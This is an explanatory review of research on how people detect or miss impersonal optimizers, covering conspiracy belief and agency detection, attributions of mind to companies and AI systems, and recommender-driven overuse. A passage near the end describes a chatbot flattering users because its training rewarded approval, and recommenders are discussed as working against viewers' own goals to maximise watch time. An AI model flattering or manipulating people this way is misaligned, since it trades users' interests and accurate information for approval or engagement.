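Van Prooijen and van Vugt compare two evolutionary explanations. According to the *by-product hypothesis*, conspiracy theories are a side effect of abilities that evolved for other purposes, such as finding patterns, detecting agents and noticing who is allied with whom. According to the *adaptive-conspiracism hypothesis*, natural selection combined these abilities into a system for detecting dangerous groups. Overlooking a planned raid could be fatal, which made it a worse mistake than imagining a plot and perhaps losing friends or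 standing.

Van Prooijen and van Vugt favour the adaptive hypothesis, partly because real conspiracies have killed many people. In some stateless societies, for example, groups of 10 to 20 men attack neighbouring villages at dawn. But van Prooijen and van Vugt call the evidence tentative, and they knew of no systematic study of conspiracy theories across hunter-gatherer societies. Planer and Sterelny's point about the harm done by false suspicion applies here too.

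Neither hypothesis gives much reason to expect that people will notice an abstract optimizer. If the mind has a system for detecting hostile groups, a training run, which is not a group of people, should not trigger it. If conspiracy theories are a by-product of general agency detection, whether people notice an optimizer depends on whether that ability responds to software.

Both hypotheses predict that people who believe in conspiracies will also see agency elsewhere. *Someone is Pulling the Strings* (Douglas, Sutton and colleagues, 2016) tested this in two online studies. One questionnaire measured anthropomorphism by asking, for instance, how much free will the average mountain has. Participants also watched Heider and Simmel's film and rated how conscious and purposeful the shapes seemed. The table shows how strongly several measures correlated with belief in conspiracy theories.

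| Measure | Study 1 (202 people) | Study 2 (330 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropomorphism questionnaire | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| Intention seen in the moving shapes | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Belief in the paranormal | Not analysed | 0.52 |
| Level of education | −0.13 | −0.26 |

The questionnaire accounted for 12% of the variation in conspiracy belief in the first study and 17% in the second, compared with 3% and 5% for the film. When Douglas and colleagues adjusted the second study's results for paranormal belief, education and other background factors, the questionnaire still predicted conspiracy belief, but the film's association with it was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

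The two measures of agency detection were also only weakly correlated, at 0.11 in the first study, which was not significant, and 0.25 in the second, so they may not reflect a single tendency. Neither measure counts hits and false alarms. Someone who says that a mountain has free will is stating a belief, and may be no more likely than anyone else to mistake the wind for a prowler.

Surveys like these can't show whether seeing agents leads people to believe in conspiracies. *Why existential threats increase conspiracy beliefs* (2025) comes closer, because it describes experiments that controlled what people read. One used threatening information about genetically modified food (278 people), and another used information about Japan's discharge of nuclear wastewater (296 people). The threats increased belief in conspiracies by other groups, and stronger agency detection statistically helped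 explain the increase. In the Amsterdam experiments, by contrast, fear did not make people more likely to report seeing a walker or hearing a voice. Perhaps a threat makes people more suspicious of one another without changing how readily they see or hear someone.

Many conspiracy theories also involve a different mistake from imagining a prowler. A person who wrongly blames the CIA for an assassination is mistaken about what it did, not about whether it exists. In *Intention Seekers*, Brotherton and French (2015) propose that people who tend to see ambiguous actions as intentional are more likely to endorse conspiracy theories. Someone with that bias could still be right about which agents are present.

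### Blaming a person for what a program did

Suppose many landlords in a city let a program set their rents, and it keeps adjusting them to bring in as much money as possible. A tenant notices that rents are rising together and decides that the landlords meet in secret. There are no meetings, so she has raised a false alarm about people. She has also missed the optimizer, because it never occurs to her that a program sets the rents. Her readiness to suspect a plot may have stopped her from looking for another explanation.

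Yet her suspicions could still be good evidence of which buildings use the program. Suppose she judges 100 buildings. The program sets the rents in 50 of them, and in the other 50 the landlords set the rent once and don't change it. She suspects a plot in 40 of the first 50 and 10 of the second. She is wrong about a plot all 50 times, but as a way of detecting an optimizer, her suspicions have a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 20%, a d′ of about 1.7. A researcher who scored only her beliefs about plots would miss this and conclude that she was just paranoid.

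Planer and Sterelny describe a similar mistake about malaria. In the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, people blamed the disease on the bad air of swamps. Mosquitoes breed in swamps, so avoiding the air would also have meant avoiding many of the mosquitoes. The mistake matters more when people try to remove the cause, because perfuming the air does nothing about mosquitoes, just as banning meetings between landlords does nothing about the program.

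Researchers could use such a ban to find out what people have recognised. People who blame secret meetings should expect the ban to stop rents rising together, while people who have noticed the program should expect no change. Asking only whether "someone" is behind the rents would not separate these two beliefs.

Reports of sorcery can't show whether people miss optimizers that have no body, because the snake was not part of any optimizing process that worked toward the man's death. A fair test needs cases where such an optimizer is present and people can describe it without inventing a culprit.

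### What Acme wants

A company can pursue revenue for decades while its staff come and go, and people can notice this without imagining a secret plot. Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz (2008) asked people to rate how natural sentences about "Acme Corp." sounded, from 1 (weird) to 7 (natural). Knobe gives a similar everyday example in Scientific American, that Microsoft "intends to adopt a new sales strategy". In *How to study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness*, Sytsma and Machery repeated the study with 51 university students. The table gives the average ratings for six of the ten sentences.

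| Acme ... | Knobe and Prinz | Sytsma and Machery |
|---|---|---|
| intends to release a new product | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| believes that its profit margin will soon increase | 6.6 | 5.8 |
| wants to change its corporate image | 6.3 | 6.1 |
| is experiencing great joy | 4.7 | 2.9 |
| is feeling excruciating pain | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| is experiencing a sudden urge to pursue internet advertising | 2.5 | 4.0 |

In both studies, people found it natural to say that a company wants, believes or intends something, and much less natural to say that it has feelings. Knobe and Prinz thought this was because people see companies as agents without conscious experience. Their evidence included a score of 6.1 for "Acme Corp. regrets its recent decision" and 2.8 for "Acme Corp. is feeling regret."

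That finding did not replicate. Sytsma and Machery noticed that only the first sentence mentioned what Acme regretted. When they moved those words to the other sentence, the version with "feeling" scored 3.9 and the one without it 3.2, though the difference was not significant. In another test, 48 people read about a company that had cut back its activity to reflect on its mistakes. They gave nearly the same ratings to the statements that it was "depressed" (4.1) and "feeling depressed" (4.0).

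The failed replication concerns feelings, so it doesn't affect the high ratings for wanting and intending. Sytsma and Machery suggest that people judge a company by what it can do. Participants found it natural to say that Acme was building a factory (6.7) and weird to say that it was eating a burrito (1.2). They may reject the idea of a joyful company because a company can't smile or laugh. If this is right, people attribute mental states that fit the behaviour they know about, and someone who knew what a training run does might find it natural to say that the run "wants" a higher score.

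However, people can find a sentence natural without believing it literally. Business news often reports what companies want, and a reader may take "Acme wants to change its image" to mean only that its directors want to. She would then be thinking of ordinary people with bodies, and her answer would not show that she recognises the company as an optimizer.

### Fish in a crowd

People seem to see less mind in someone who looks like part of a close-knit group. If talk about a company is only talk about its members, people should still see the members of such a group as having minds of their own. In *Lost in the crowd*, Morewedge, Chandler and colleagues (2013) first asked 84 commuters in Boston to rate the mind of an imaginary sea creature in a tank. The more identical companions the creature had, the less mind the commuters attributed to it.

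People may pay less attention to each creature when there are more of them, so the next three experiments always showed five. Some participants saw a target that seemed to belong with the other four, and others saw one that looked different or swam apart. In a fifth experiment, students rated three university employees in a photograph on traits such as curiosity, imagination and impulsiveness.

| Target | Participants | Scale | Part of the group | Apart from it |
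|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creature of the same or a different species | 157 | 0 to 4 | 1.47 | 1.91 |
| Creature of the same or a different colour | 97 | 1 to 5 | 2.64 | 3.03 |
| Creature close to the others or at a distance | 281 | 1 to 7 | 3.87 | 4.32 |
| Employees in uniform or in their own clothes | 66 | 0 to 100 | 41.1 | 47.8 |

The differences were modest but always in the same direction. The effect seems to depend on how the group looks. Students who saw the employees in their own clothes but read that they normally wore uniforms gave an average rating of 46.8, close to that of students who knew nothing about the uniforms. If the same is true of companies, someone who reads about Acme in a newspaper may see as much mind in its employees as in anyone else.

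Morewedge and colleagues also cite earlier research on groups with a shared goal, in which people thought that the group's plans governed its members and that each member was less likely to think for itself. This suggests that people can treat a group as an agent. But participants in the five experiments never rated the mind of the group as a whole, so the results don't show whether people attribute more mind to a group when they attribute less to its members.

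Asking participants what a company will do after its staff are replaced would test this more directly. Suppose they learn that Acme has been trying to sell more sugary drinks and that all its directors have just retired. If they take "Acme wants" to mean that those directors want something, they should be unsure what the company will do next. If they think of Acme as an optimizer, they should expect the new directors to keep trying to increase sales, because the company will reward or dismiss them according to the results.

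The same participants could then learn about a video recommender that its developers retrain every night to increase watch time, and whose original engineers have all left. The researcher would ask what the recommender will do when a viewer loses interest in cooking videos. Participants who expect Acme to keep pushing sales, but don't expect the recommender to look for other videos that hold the viewer's attention, would recognise an optimizer made of people but not one made of software.

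## Surveys and experiments on how people see software

Researchers can also ask people about software, usually by having them rate how much mind a system has. Most of these surveys are about chatbots or AI in general, so they provide little evidence about programs that rank videos or set rents. But one large study used the same scale for programs that talk and programs that don't, and its results don't fit the idea that people see agency only in things with a body or a voice.

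### What Americans think of AI in general

The Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey has tracked American adults' views on AI since 2021. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compares two samples from a late 2024 wave: 1,099 people recruited to match the US population and 1,510 from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit study participants.

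| | Representative sample | Prolific sample |
|---|---|---|
| Average mind perception, out of 100 | 45.6 | 40.6 |
| Believe that sentient AIs already exist | 17% | 11% |
| Are not sure whether they exist | 38% | 25% |
| Have had a conversation with a robot or AI | 29% | 64% |

The Prolific volunteers had more experience of AI but saw less mind in it. Their experience doesn't seem to explain their lower ratings, because people with more exposure to AI tended to rate it higher. Studies that recruit from Prolific may underestimate how much mind Americans in general see in AI.

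Many AIMS questions are about "robots/AIs" as a single group. Respondents may picture a robot from a film, and probably don't picture the program that chose their last video. Almost half of the representative sample (48%) reported no experiences with robots or AIs, although 70% owned a smart device. The other answer options were things like having a conversation with an AI or reading a book about AI ethics, so a person could use a recommender every day and still truthfully choose "no experiences". The 48% figure therefore may not show that people don't count ranking programs as AI.

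*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports on earlier waves, which collected 3,500 responses in 2021 and 2023 and asked about some particular kinds of AI. People attributed less mind to large language models, the programs behind chatbots, than to AIs in general. About 20% believed that some existing AI was sentient, but only 10% believed this of ChatGPT. People seem to answer the general question with something more impressive in mind than the chatbots they could use at the time.

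The survey also asked how much moral concern people felt for 11 kinds of AI. They felt the most for digital copies of human brains and humanlike robots, and the least for video game characters. These answers are about welfare, though, and a person can know exactly what a training run is optimizing for without caring about its welfare.

Anthis and colleagues distinguish four risks: people can attribute too much agency, too little agency, too much experience, or too little experience, where experience means the capacity to feel. The table gives an example of each risk.

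| | Too much | Too little |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Customers blame a chatbot for a policy that managers chose | A viewer doesn't suspect that a program is working to keep her watching |
| Experience | A user stays up late to comfort a chatbot that feels nothing | People mistreat a system that can suffer |

Only the top right risk involves missing an optimizer. A single average score for "mind" can hide this risk, because someone who overrates what a system feels and underrates what it pursues may end up with an ordinary score.

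### A robot puppy and a chess program

Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, measured agency and experience separately. They showed each of 975 Americans from Prolific a random 13 of 26 things, with a picture and a two-sentence description of each. Fourteen of the 26 were AI systems. Participants rated how far each thing could "make plans and work towards goals" and how far it could exercise self-control. Its agency score was the average of the two ratings.

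| What people rated | Face, body or conversation? | Agency, from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| A rock | No | 4.0 |
| Jennie, a robot puppy | Face and moving body | 21.9, the lowest of the AI systems |
| DALL-E, which makes pictures from written requests | No | Well below AlphaZero |
| ChatGPT | Conversation | Near the middle of the AI systems |
| AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go | No | Above ChatGPT |
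| Cicero, which negotiates in the board game Diplomacy | Conversation | 39.4, the highest of the AI systems |
| A corporation | No | Well above every AI system |
| An adult human | All of them | 93.7 |

People in the study attributed less agency to Jennie, the puppy, than to any other AI system, even though it has a face, limbs, realistic movements and a voice. AlphaZero has none of these features, yet people rated its agency higher than that of all three chatbots, although the differences were small. These results are the opposite of what we would expect if people credited agency mainly to things with animate cues. The corporation, another optimizer that nobody can see, was rated higher than all of these systems.

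DALL-E and AlphaZero are the most useful pair, because neither has a body or makes conversation. DALL-E produces a picture and stops, like the face recogniser that fails the test for an optimizing system, while AlphaZero steers toward a win whatever its opponent does. Participants attributed clearly more agency to AlphaZero than to DALL-E, so they could apparently tell an optimizer from a non-optimizer without animate cues. But this is only one pair, and the programs differ in other ways, such as how clever chess seems.

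Participants also had considerable help from the description, which said that AlphaZero develops advanced strategies and plays better than the best humans. People get no similar description when they open a video website. Ladak and colleagues found that people will accept that a bodiless program pursues a goal once someone has described what it does, but this leaves open whether they would have noticed by themselves. None of the 26 things in the study was a ranking program, a pricing program or a training run.

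Animate cues seemed to matter more for the other ratings. Jennie scored highest of the AI systems on experience, with 16.9, while ChatGPT's capacity for pleasure and pain was not rated significantly differently from a rock's. Participants also rated how wrong it would be for each thing to harm a person and how much it would deserve to be held responsible for a bad outcome. On these questions, a self-driving Tesla scored highest of the AI systems, with 54.6. The next three, a mental health chatbot, a humanoid robot and a companion chatbot, all talk. AlphaZero and Cicero were near the bottom, despite having the highest agency scores.

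So people may be readier to blame a program that talks to them than one that doesn't. But Ladak and colleagues suggest that the ratings may reflect how much harm each program can do. A chess program can hardly hurt anyone, whereas a car can run someone over and a mental health chatbot can give terrible advice. A program that sets rents would help to separate the two explanations, since it can do serious harm without talking to anyone.

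### When a low rating is right

If people gave a video recommender an average agency score of 25, that wouldn't show they had missed an optimizer. The score includes a rating for self-control, which a recommender doesn't exercise in any ordinary sense, so a low rating there may be correct. Someone who rates the recommender 80 for working toward goals and 10 for self-control averages 45, as does someone who rates it 45 on both, but the first person has recognised the optimizer, while the second may just be unsure what the questions mean.

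Ratings can also change when the system stays the same. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) reports that people see less mind in AI than in living things, though this depends on context. For example, it cites research in which people attributed more mind to a robot after imagining others treating it kindly. Imagined kindness is not evidence of what the robot can do, so at least one of the two ratings must have been inaccurate.

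Some people also tend to give lower scores than others, so a score of 25 is hard to interpret unless the same people also rate programs that optimize for nothing. People who gave 25 to the recommender and 5 to a program that shuffles videos would be distinguishing the two better, despite their lower scores, than people who gave 70 to both.

### Why talk is so persuasive

Conversation affects people even when they know they are talking to software. They apologise to a coding assistant for unclear instructions, or feel reassured when a chatbot "listens". Macrine (2026), in *The Embodied Hijack*, argues that the usual explanation, an overactive agency detector, explains why people first get the impression that somebody is there, but not why the impression persists after they have accepted that nobody is.

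Macrine's explanation is that, until recently, only living bodies could hold a fluent conversation. Masks, puppets, writing and recorded voices were partial exceptions, but each had a person behind it and none could keep up a conversation by itself. People therefore came to treat fluent replies as a sign of a living speaker.

As long as only living speakers produced fluent replies, a single reply was enough to establish that there was a speaker, however unlikely that had seemed beforehand. If half of the fluent replies a person reads come from software, the odds that a given reply has a living author are only 1 to 1. Someone whose gut reaction still relies on the old certainty will feel that somebody is there every time.

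The idea that language is a sign of mind is much older than chatbots. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* notes that Descartes considered the apt use of words the only reliable outward sign of thought. It also suggests the name "linguistic pareidolia" for seeing a mind in text, by analogy with seeing a face in a cloud. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) describes research on eight features that can make a chatbot seem conscious:

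- reflecting on its own thinking
- logical reasoning
- empathy
- emotionality
- knowledge
- fluency
- unexpectedness
- expressing a subjective point of view

A video recommender might show two of these, by matching a viewer's tastes and by surprising her, whereas an engineer sees a training run as a chart.

Macrine predicts that people's reactions to a system will depend on how many of the old signals it gives, whatever they believe about it. One experiment partly supports this. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (December 2025) reports that a month of exposure to an AI that sought a relationship with users raised their impression that AI seems conscious by 11.0 percentage points. Their belief that AI really is conscious rose by 4.9 points, and most participants still rejected it. The impression rose more than twice as much as the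 belief, as Macrine would expect if signals affect people directly. But the belief rose too, so the two aren't as separate as the prediction requires.

AlphaZero's high score looks like a problem for this account, which seems to imply that chatbots should score highest. Macrine could reply that participants were reading about ChatGPT, not talking to it. In an earlier study that Ladak and colleagues describe, people rated ChatGPT's agency and experience higher after seeing its replies to three short prompts. Macrine's account also concerns immediate reactions, whereas a rating gives people time to think.

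The account's implications for programs that don't talk are less clear. Silence is weak evidence against an agent, because a hunting leopard is silent too, so people may not conclude from it that a training run is aimless. More likely, nothing prompts them to consider whether the run has an aim. If someone asks, as Ladak and colleagues did about AlphaZero, they can give a sensible answer. If so, a sentence describing the program might be enough to make them consider the question.

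A voice can also draw attention to the chatbot and away from the process that trained it. A chatbot may flatter people because its training rewarded answers that users rated highly. A user who enjoys the flattery may decide that the chatbot likes her. She then attributes too much experience to the chatbot and misses the optimizer, which is the training process that pushed it to seek her approval. Her readiness to see a mind doesn't help her notice that process, and may hide it by giving her a satisfying explanation.

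### The case of the video recommender

Recognising an optimizer matters most if it helps people avoid harm. Crook sets four general conditions for blaming a harm partly on a failure to recognise an AI system, and applies them to people who can't stop watching videos.

The first condition is that the viewer is harmed by acting against goals she has chosen on reflection. Crook cites research in which many users report spending more time than they would like on platforms where AI organises the content. He also cites evidence that excessive use is correlated with poor mental health, but unhappiness may be what leads people to watch more videos. The users' reports are enough to meet this condition, as long as people are right about what they would prefer.

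The system must also behave as though it gained from her acting against those goals. Companies often keep their exact measures secret, but many sell advertising and so depend on holding people's attention. Crook infers that their systems behave as though they were maximising something close to time spent. This makes a recommender adversarial only to some viewers at some times. If it keeps a man watching films about trains, it serves his goals on a free afternoon when he wants to watch three of them, but works against them at two in the morning when he meant to be asleep.

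The harm must also depend on the system's agential properties, such as learning and goal-directedness. Crook cites a 2018 study in which recommender systems increased excessive use of video websites, and a 2020 study in which personalisation increased people's attachment to social media and led to addictive behaviour. The second study is better evidence for this, because personalisation requires a system to adapt to its user. But a simple list of the most popular videos might also lead to excessive viewing. The best test would compare a recommender that learns with a fixed list of equally good videos.

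The first three conditions are plausible for at least some viewers, but they would be just as plausible if every viewer knew what the program was doing. Only the fourth condition concerns under-detection. It requires that a viewer would have been harmed less if she had recognised the system as an agent. Crook reasons that people who notice a possible adversary consider how it might thwart them and take precautions, while people who don't notice one stop monitoring themselves and slip into habits.

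PsyPost's commentary *The psychology behind our anxiety toward black box algorithms* suggests that when recommendations become a little too accurate, people find them intrusive and begin to suspect manipulation. It gives no figures for how common this is. If it is common, many viewers have recognised the recommender and kept watching, which would count against the fourth condition.

### Changing the name

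Crook's evidence for the fourth condition comes from experiments in which researchers vary the name they give a system. If calling a system "AI" makes it seem more like an agent, and people then behave differently, recognising an agent may change behaviour.

*It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2022) reports two studies of whether the name given to a system that makes decisions about people affects how it is seen. The first, with 397 participants, compared ten names and measured perceptions of the system, including how complex and how humanlike it seemed. The second, with 622 participants, compared six of the names and a human manager, and measured trust and fairness. The names affected both perceptions and trust. According to Tech Monitor, a technology news site, people in the second study considered "artificial intelligence" less trustworthy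 and less fair than the alternatives, and "statistical model" the most trustworthy and fairest. The kind of task the system performed mattered more than its name.

This finding fits Crook's argument, since less trust could mean more caution. But his other source, which reports three studies of how people respond after a system makes a mistake, suggests the opposite. People responded more favourably when the researchers had called the system "AI", which suggested something complex that learns, than when they had called it "algorithmic", which suggested something simple that follows rules. The more agential name made people more forgiving. A forgiving viewer who gets a dull recommendation will give the program another chance, and may keep watching for another hour.

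Two newer preregistered studies don't resolve the conflict. In *The influence of terminology on use and preference in algorithmic systems*, Chacon, Montecino and colleagues (2026) found that people consistently preferred a system called an "algorithm" to one called a "chatbot". If "chatbot" sounds more like an agent, this fits with the lower trust in "artificial intelligence". But the word may also remind people of unhelpful customer service.

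These experiments bear only indirectly on the fourth condition. It requires that a name or notice make people recognise the system as agential, that this recognition make them more careful, and that the care reduce the harm. The naming experiments don't isolate the first step, because "AI" and "statistical model" differ in how complicated, modern and scientific they sound as well as in how agential. They also measured trust or reactions to errors, and none followed people who were trying to stop watching videos.

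Seeing software as an agent could even make people less wary of it. *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs* describes research in which people who saw the voice assistant Alexa as humanlike also trusted it more, and people trusted self-driving cars more when the cars had a name, a voice and a gender. Crook's runner is careful around a growling dog, but people also recognise their friends as agents, and this rarely makes them wary. A viewer who thinks of the recommender as a friend who knows her taste sees it as an agent, and may watch more as a result. To protect herself, she probably needs to know what the program is optimizing for, and it may not matter whether she thinks of it as an agent.

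Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, ran three experiments with medical decisions and found that warning people about biases and errors in AI made them less likely to adopt those biases. These experiments are closer to the fourth condition than the naming studies are, because they measured whether people made worse decisions. However, the warnings were about mistakes, and a recommender that keeps someone up until two in the morning isn't making a mistake by the measure it optimizes. A warning that the recommender might be wrong could leave that person no better prepared.

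A similar experiment could test the fourth condition. Participants would decide in advance how long to watch videos each evening, and all would get the same recommender. One group would see no notice, a second would see a notice that people often watch for longer than they intend, and a third would see a notice that the program changes its list to keep them watching. If Crook is right, the third group should go over their limits by the least. If the second group did just as well, recognising the optimizer would have added nothing beyond a reminder about their own habits.
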